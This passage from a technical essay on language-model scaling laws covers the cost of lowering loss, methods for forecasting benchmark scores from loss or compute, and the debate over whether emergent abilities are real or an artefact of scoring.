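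The numbers for large models support this quite well. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies a compute exponent of 0.178, and Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.16 from the same runs by a different method, both close to 1/6. But Barkeshli and colleagues also saw the size exponent change, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed value. The data exponent varied too, from about 0.3 to 0.6, when they fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues describe an early stage of training, before predictions become confident. They also call universality a hypothesis that needs more testing.

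They also infer that the number of updates limits pre-training more than the amount of distinct text does, although Chai and Xiong's results on repeated text show that this holds only up to a point.

Even a theory that matched every measured exponent would not guarantee that the trend continues. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, progress could slow if further gains required features in dimensions that smaller models had ignored. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, the line would bend wherever the frequencies of skills stopped following a power law. The fits are also uncertain. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted constants changed noticeably with the range of runs included, which the usual confidence intervals do not account for. They also point out that better tuning could help small models more than large ones and so change the slope.

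### The price of a lower loss

In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05). Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Even a 10% reduction takes about eight times the compute.

This calculation assumes that the whole loss can be removed. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss can make a fitted exponent less than half its proper value. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, only the part of the loss above 1.82 nats can fall, and it falls with compute C as C^(−0.178). Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. With Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6, it takes 64 times.

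The table starts from Chinchilla, which used 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and extends both formulas. Losses are in nats per token.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, falling as C^(−0.05) | Loss, corrected Chinchilla formula | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.156 |
| 10 times | 1.76 | 1.92 | 0.103 |
| 100 times | 1.57 | 1.89 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 times | 1.24 | 1.85 | 0.030 |
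| 1 million times | 0.99 | 1.83 | 0.013 |

With only ten times the compute, the simple power law predicts a loss below the other formula's irreducible loss. But Pearce and Song showed that the two formulas give similar curves for small models, so a good fit at small scale could not have been evidence for one over the other.

Because of the irreducible term, each halving applies only to the reducible part of the loss, so it takes less compute but also achieves less. Training with 49 times Chinchilla's compute would lower the total loss by 0.078 nats, or 4%. The next halving would take another factor of 49 and remove only 0.039 nats, so each nat removed would take about 98 times as much compute. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because more than half of it is irreducible.

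Developers have been able to afford these increases because their budgets have grown so fast. If pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, a 49-fold increase takes 2.8 years and a millionfold increase takes ten. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the cost of training rises about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that suggest OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. Cost should rise more slowly than compute as chips improve, so the two growth rates are hard to reconcile and give only a rough idea of the pace. If a $10 billion bill grew fivefold every year, it would reach $1.25 trillion after three years.

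### Is it a poor bargain?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws describe very poor returns, even though models have improved remarkably quickly as developers scaled them up. The millionfold figure illustrates this most starkly. Allowing for irreducible loss lowers it to about fiftyfold for each halving of the reducible loss. That is still a large increase, and the developer has to repeat it for every further halving.

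In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will bring models with modest budgets close to the performance of the best ones, even if the richest developers keep increasing their compute faster. Under the loss formula, if two developers use equally good methods and the same kind of data, the poorer one trails by at most its own reducible loss, even if its rival has infinite compute. That limit is 0.16 nats for a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget and 0.08 nats for one with 49 times as much.

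This argument applies to predicting a fixed kind of text, and it depends on the irreducible loss, which is uncertain. The original Chinchilla fit has an irreducible loss of 1.69, a value that would leave the same developer up to 0.25 nats behind. The formula also leaves out anything a richer developer gains from post-training or longer reasoning.

Sara Hooker, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), questions whether training compute still reliably predicts performance, since the relationship between them is uncertain and changing quickly. Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, compares language models with airliners, which stopped getting faster after the Boeing 747 because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and noise of supersonic flight. He thinks small models are already good enough for many tasks, and describes a leading model that built an elaborate testing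 system before fixing a display error with two lines of code. He suggests that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done that job better. His examples concern everyday tasks, so they are weak evidence about the value of a larger model for work that current models can't do.

A small difference in average loss can accompany a large practical difference, which is the main reply to the pessimists. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.03 to 0.05 nats per token lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Some of that gain came from better training methods. Small differences also add up across tokens, so a loss that is 0.03 nats per token lower makes the correct text of a 1,000-token passage e³⁰, or about 10¹³, times as probable.

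The average also doesn't show where the improvement occurs. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that losses close to zero were by far the most common, but that most of the average came from tokens with much higher losses. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and that learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 5% to 61%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.5, but the average falls by only 0.0025. By the corrected formula, a developer at Chinchilla's budget could get a reduction of that size with about 10% more compute. Whether it is worth the extra compute depends on the skill, and the same reduction could equally come from slightly better predictions of punctuation.

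## Predicting task performance from loss and compute

To forecast a benchmark score, a developer also needs to know how scores relate to loss or compute. Ganguli and colleagues use the term *smooth general capability scaling* for two regularities that tend to occur together. Loss on a broad range of text falls predictably as models, data and compute grow, and performance on many tasks improves on average as loss falls. Task performance improves much less regularly than loss does. Progress on a particular task may not be smooth, and some abilities appear abruptly.

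### A language model as a film recommender

Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict film ratings to see how far general improvement carries over to a commercially useful task. They used MovieLens 1M, a standard collection of a million ratings, from 1 to 5, that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films. They held back 10,000 ratings as a test. For each one, they gave the model a sentence with the person's age, gender and occupation and up to 500 of their other ratings. The sentence ended just before the missing rating. The prediction was the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each as the next token. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 give a prediction of 4.2.

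The models had no special training for this task, yet their error fell smoothly with size, from 1.06 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Random guessing gives 1.91. Predicting each film's average rating for every viewer gives 0.98, so even the largest model gained only a little from information about the viewer's tastes. The best specialised system reached 0.82, after training on about a hundred times as many ratings.

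Ganguli and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a language model would match that system at 800 trillion parameters, about 4,600 times the size of GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would require 16,000 trillion tokens of text, more than 50 times the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. The number is unreliable because the trend was extended so far, but it was enough reason to advise against building recommenders this way. Ganguli and colleagues noted that the result might have been different for a model fine-tuned on ratings.

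### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described forecasts of the model's loss and coding ability made from much smaller training runs. The coding forecast used HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs and automatic tests check them. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated it across a roughly thousandfold increase in compute.

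OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of a model's pass rate rather than its plain average score. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass the tests. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100, the logarithm rises by 2.3, as much as when it goes from one attempt in ten to every attempt. The first improvement would barely change the plain average score. The logarithm therefore shows a usable trend even for models that almost always fail, though it is undefined for a problem that a model never solves. OpenAI also found that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

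Meta forecast the accuracy of Llama 3 (2024) on multiple-choice benchmarks in two steps. It first related training compute to the loss on the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length. This loss changes smoothly even while the model is still picking wrong options. Meta then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from this loss. The curve is flat near chance, rises as the correct answer becomes more likely than the others, and flattens again near the maximum.

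An invented example shows the weakness of working in two steps. Suppose that accuracy on questions with four options follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 0.8))),

where L is the loss on the correct answer. At a loss of 0.80 the model gets 62.5% right. If the first step had forecast 0.85, the second would turn this into 53%, an error of 9 points. Near the top of the curve, where the true loss is 0.40, the same mistake of 0.05 nats costs less than one point. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depends heavily on where the new model lands on the curve.

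### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, left out the intermediate step. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice benchmarks they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20.

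The formula is a power law in the logarithm of accuracy, and it produces an S-shaped curve without a second step. Suppose a model has a rescaled accuracy Q of 5%, so that −ln Q is 3.0, and α is such that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. Accuracy then rises from 5% to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83% with each tenfold increase in compute. The gains grow at first and then shrink, although −ln Q halves each time.

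To test the law, the team fitted it to runs with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared its predictions with those of a power law that can bend once and two versions of the two-step method. The table gives the average errors over their benchmarks.

| Method | Error in percentage points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
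| Direct power law with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, with an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

In the paper's separate results for twelve benchmarks, the direct law's average error is somewhat higher, at 2.0 points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step method has larger errors because its second step amplifies mistakes in the loss forecast.

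They also extended the law to models trained with other ratios of tokens to parameters:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

This is the Chinchilla formula without its irreducible term, which is unnecessary because a perfect model could in principle answer every question. Some benchmarks include mislabelled or ambiguous questions, so the team offers a version with a lower ceiling for them. The average error was 1.8 points on larger runs and on runs with 160 tokens per parameter that the team had kept out of the fit.

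Another version covers repeated attempts at coding problems, where a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts passes. For a given model, −ln Q falls roughly as a power law in k, and it falls faster for models with more training compute. Its average error on held-out results was 2.8 points.

These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate much less far than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation. The team also excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fit, because their scores were too noisy, so the method can't forecast performance on a benchmark until small models begin to succeed at it. The constants also depend on the training data. When the team trained a second set of models only on C4, a collection of web pages, eight benchmarks still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. All the results are for models straight after pre-training.

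### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others, who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its results closely fitted

y = a × e^(cx) + b,

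where y is the task score, x is the loss on a test text, and a, b and c are constants. The score is then a straight line when one plots it against e^(cx).

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this description. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by looking at their curves and gave no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another researcher might count a few tasks differently.

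Better models also do better on some tasks outside the 39%. Performance on these tasks stays flat and then rises steeply, and an S-shaped curve describes it well. But a developer who has seen only the flat part can't tell where the rise will begin.

In the same study by Gadre and others, the average error over many tasks followed a nearly straight line when plotted against loss on suitable axes. The average was therefore predictable even though most of the individual tasks were not, a combination Ganguli and colleagues had described. A developer can have a good forecast of whether the next model will be better overall without being able to reliably predict its performance on the task a customer cares about.

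A task that is predictable in one laboratory's experiments may not be predictable in another's. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and others, and three of them show how much results can differ. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise. Lourie and colleagues had to drop another task because a version of the testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct.

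Lourie and colleagues disagree with Krajewski and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, fitted separate laws for two data mixtures, chose twelve popular benchmarks, and left out scores near chance. Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks, including some on which models barely improved, and required performance to follow a particular relation to loss. Krajewski and colleagues limit their claim to fixed data and to models above a compute threshold that varies by task. A developer can keep the data fixed, but meeting the second condition is harder because the threshold for a new task is unknown until some model passes it.

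### Why models with the same loss can differ

Two models can have the same average loss but different losses on particular kinds of tokens. Suppose a tenth of the tokens are the results of calculations. One model has a loss of 3.8 nats on these and 1.8 on the rest, while another has 2.9 and 1.9, so both average 2.0. On a typical calculation, the second model gives the correct result a probability of 5.5%, compared with 2.2% for the first, so it will probably do better on a mathematics test.

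Differences like this arise easily when models learn from different text, and which model looks better can then depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which group appeared to do better.

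Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested how well loss on ordinary web text predicts task performance across models from different developers. They ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, by loss and by score on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and professional knowledge. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models differ in post-training as well as in their data, so the low correlation can't all be due to pre-training.

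Loss predicts task performance far better when the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan and others (2025), whose evidence Lourie and colleagues relied on in their 2026 study of small models, found that loss and ability corresponded even when model size, training settings, architecture and tokenizer changed. But Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models with almost identical loss performed quite differently.

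If models with the same loss do equally well on a task, a developer who keeps the data fixed can compare two designs by their loss alone. Predicting a task score is harder, because the score may not change smoothly as loss falls, for example from 2.1 to 1.9.

### Looking at individual tokens

A forecast might improve by using the loss on each token separately, if averaging hides useful information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast this way, using 144 public training runs that cover six model sizes and 24 datasets. The network takes the probabilities a language model gives to 256,000 tokens of test text, along with the model's task scores from the first 20% of its training run, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

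Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to average loss. The network was more accurate even though the curve used the true loss at each later point in training. The curve's errors were about four times as large on model families unlike those used to fit it as on familiar ones. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

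The comparison also puts the S-shaped curve at a disadvantage, because it did not use the early scores of the run it was predicting. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of their network that used only those scores, without the loss. The table gives average errors in percentage points for five of the tasks.

| Task | S-shaped curve from average loss | Network with early scores only | Network with early scores and average probability | Network with early scores and separate tokens |
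|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

On most tasks, the early scores account for most of the improvement. Adding the separate token probabilities helps further, whereas adding only their average often makes the forecast worse. This supports the idea that averaging discards useful information, but the effect is modest on tasks such as MMLU. A developer also has to complete the first fifth of a training run before the method can forecast the rest.

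Patel and colleagues test the candidate model on worked solutions to the benchmark's own problems, written by a stronger model or a human expert, rather than on web pages. At each token they record, for instance, whether the expert's choice was among the model's five most probable tokens and how uncertain the model was. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 scores from a single forward pass per problem. A model that can't yet finish a solution may still assign high probability to each of the expert's steps, so these scores can show progress before accuracy does.

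The best single score chosen without knowledge of the target benchmark had an average correlation of 0.54 with the true ranking of the 18 models. The score chosen most often was agreement with the expert on rare words. A weighted combination of scores reached 0.81. The team found the weights using results on four benchmarks and tested them on the other two, so the method still needs some benchmark scores.

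The team also used the scores of models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 collections of text as training data for a model with a billion parameters. These rankings were as accurate as rankings from tests of task performance and took about a ten-thousandth of the compute. Forecasts that extrapolated scores from early in training over an 18-fold increase in compute had about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute.

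### When small models score zero

Performance is hardest to forecast on tasks where every affordable model scores near zero, because many different curves fit such results equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would solve nearly all the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, but it solved 12%.

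They got around this by making the problems easier in small steps. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Even weak models then solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly as the hint grows. The researchers fitted one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂ H + β₃)).

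Here H is the size of the hint, σ is the standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, A and B set the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor for models that can only guess. Compute (C) and hints enter the same sum, so one extra unit of H has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in C. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model.

The main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, their scores on GSM8K stayed near zero up to about 10²² operations. When the models were shown half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

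To forecast better from the weakest models, the team used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has read the solution influences each token the weaker model writes. Using models with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, across a thousandfold increase in compute. The prediction from an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

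Van Adrichem and colleagues mostly report cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others did not, which are the hardest cases for the ordinary method. The Delphi forecasts also needed several training runs at each size. With a single run at most sizes, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. And the method requires a worked solution for every problem, which may be hard to get for tasks that no current model or available expert can do.

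### Learning from models that already exist

All these methods need either a series of training runs or detailed access to a model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, which instead use the published scores of models that other developers have trained. As Patel and colleagues describe it, the method infers an underlying measure of capability from many models' scores on many benchmarks. This measure replaces loss in the two-step method, and the researcher relates it to both compute and the task of interest. The method requires no new training, but enough existing models must score above chance.

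In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a developer can expect to reach after good post-training, given the amount of pre-training compute. They collected public results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Models with the same pre-training compute had widely different scores, so they estimated the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed, rather than the average. They did this by fitting an S-shaped curve, penalising each point a model scored above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point below it.

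The table shows the estimated boundary at 10²⁴ operations, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's training compute.

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Did the boundary hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH, varied hard tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro, professional knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MATH level 5, competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
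| MUSR, reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above the boundary, because developers were getting better results from the same pre-training compute.

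Accounting for compute made the boundary only modestly more accurate. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve differed from the target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The tests also stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so they measure whether the relation holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models. The boundary is based only on models that developers chose to release, so the true limit could be higher if there is a better training method that few of them use.

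Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with the scores of models that had only been pre-trained. Those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, whereas the boundary for post-trained models rose much more steadily. The pre-trained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on competition mathematics and instruction-following. For those two kinds of task, a forecast based only on pre-trained models' scores would greatly underestimate what the models can reach after post-training.

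## Abilities that appear abruptly at scale

On some tasks, small models score near zero and larger ones do much better. Ganguli and colleagues call this pattern *abrupt specific capability scaling* and contrast it with the smooth decline in average loss. They give three examples from some of the largest models of the time.

| Task | Models | Score of smaller models | Score of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
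| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | Gopher | under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs | Google's program-synthesis models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the small models in Gopher's series did little better than chance. The programming models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then doubled their score when their size next doubled.

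It is hard to tell how abrupt the first two rises were, because Brown and colleagues trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the next model below Gopher in its series has only 7.1 billion. Accuracy may have climbed steadily across those gaps. The programming result is better evidence of a steep rise because one model is only twice the size of the other, though 13% is still a low score.

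### How a smooth average hides a sudden change

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance on one task to forecasting the weather on a single day, which is harder than forecasting the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss hardly moves.

If one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 80% lowers the average loss by only 0.0000044 nats. The random variation that Kaplan and colleagues measured between training runs is thousands of times larger, so nobody could spot the new ability in the loss curve.

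This shows that sudden changes can occur within a smooth average, but it doesn't explain why a particular ability would appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear when or why this happens.

### Abilities nobody has tested for

A developer can also miss an ability because nobody gives the model the input that would reveal it. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players could get the model to discuss any topic, so a narrow product gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

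Researchers also tested language models on a task nobody had designed them to do, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. The test used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for whom COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, had made predictions. The language models read a short description of each defendant. Their accuracy rose with size, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

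The bias also grew with scale. Among people who did not reoffend, the largest model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones if the description mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often if it did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for this purpose, and chose the example because the potential harm is obvious.

Accuracy on this task didn't jump, so it is an example of an untested ability rather than an abrupt one. The two problems make each other worse, though, because testing small models can't reveal a harmful ability that exists only in large ones, and testing large models reveals it only if somebody thinks to look for it. Other harms are easier to foresee, such as the toxicity of generated text, which rose smoothly with model size in the same study.

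### Emergent abilities and BIG-bench

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this pattern its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." As scale increases, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it, so researchers can't predict the rise from the smaller models' scores. The term comes from physics and biology, and Wei and colleagues trace their use of it to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

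*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) presented BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Wei and colleagues took much of their evidence from it, added results from other studies, and listed the smallest scale at which each ability had appeared. The table gives some of their examples.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
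|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling apart the senses of a word | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefit from writing out the steps of a mathematics problem | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

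The last row is a technique rather than a task. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until models reach a certain scale. Fine-tuning on instructions was another example. In the first study they cite, it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion.

Performance on a task can stay flat as models grow and then improve at a larger scale, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, and its performance rose well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

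But the threshold for a given task varies between model families. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 models began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² operations and Google's LaMDA models at about 10²³, about five times as many. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, but LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design could explain this, but because of the cost, nobody had tested each difference separately.

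"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also classified 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand as emergent, smoothly improving or flat, and set aside about 40 that were too noisy or fit none of these categories. What counts as "near chance" is a matter of judgement, so two researchers had to agree on every task labelled emergent. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still performed at chance on dozens of tasks.

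Srivastava and colleagues found that the tasks on which models show sudden "breakthroughs" often involve several steps or have a brittle scoring rule, under which a small change in the answer makes a large difference to the score. Tasks on which performance improves gradually tend to depend on knowledge or memory.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that, for a given task and model family, emergent abilities appear because of the measure the researcher chooses. Smooth progress can look like a jump if the measure gives credit only for a perfect answer.

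If a model gets each token of a k-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k.

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Accuracy on each token improves steadily, but the score for a 20-token answer stays near zero until each token is almost always right. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that having few models to compare makes the improvement look more abrupt. If a developer trains only two models, with token accuracies of 50% and 95%, the score on five-token answers jumps from 3% to 77%.

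The same reasoning makes the jump in GPT-3's addition scores look less abrupt. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, a score below 1% means that it gets fewer than 22% of digits right, a score of 8% means 43%, and a score of 80% means 93%. These figures are only rough, because a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits, so real errors are not independent. But Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that Schaeffer and colleagues had seen similar gradual improvement when they measured how much of the digit sequence models predicted correctly.

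The argument also implies that some jumps are predictable. Taking logarithms,

−ln(p^k) = k × (−ln p),

so if the loss on each answer token, −ln p, falls as a power law in compute, −ln of the exact-match score does too. This is the form that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly to benchmark scores. A longer answer multiplies the curve by a constant and moves the visible rise to a higher compute budget. If ten times the compute halves the loss on each token, an answer four times as long needs two extra halvings, or 100 times the compute, to reach the same score.

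Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." His claim is about the cause of the jump, and someone who uses the model may care more about the jump itself. A person who needs correct sums gets little from a model that gets two digits out of three right. If the true sum is 112, an answer of 912 has two correct digits but is off by 800. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point, that a measure also has to reflect whether the model has mastered the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, leaves open whether an ability counts as emergent if it looks sudden on one measure and gradual on a finer one.

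### What remains under continuous measures

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They measured the loss on the correct answers, as well as the score, for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA models improved suddenly. On all six, the loss was already falling while the score was still near chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where the score jumped, so the change was less abrupt when measured by loss but did not disappear.

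They also tried scoring rules that give partial credit for answers that resemble the correct one, and the sudden rise remained on all three tasks. However, some of these rules reward matching runs of several words, so those rules are not linear either.

The other three tasks were multiple-choice, where the loss can fall even if the model gets no better at picking the right answer. The loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Consider a model that cannot tell which of two options is right. If it picks one at random and gives it 99%, its average loss is 2.3 nats, but if it gives each option 50%, its loss is only 0.69. On the real tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at a certain scale, which was also where accuracy rose.

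Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They measured progress by pre-training loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on enough data can beat a larger one, as Chinchilla beat Gopher. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 benchmarks after roughly every 43 billion tokens.

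At the same loss, models of different sizes had nearly the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K math problems. Another 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

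For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which also began to rise only once the loss fell below the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but it was still no better than guessing. A model that is certain of one of four options, chosen at random, has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, its score is

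(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. It has to score below 0.75 to show any knowledge of the answers.

Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. Their formula sets performance at zero, meaning chance, for any loss above a threshold η, and lets it rise as the loss falls below η. With a fixed amount of data, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is what would remain for an infinitely large model. The ability then appears at

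N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. With an exponent of 0.348, the value from the corrected Chinchilla fit, a task whose threshold is 0.3 nats above L∞ needs a model 2.3 times as large as one whose threshold is 0.4 nats above it.

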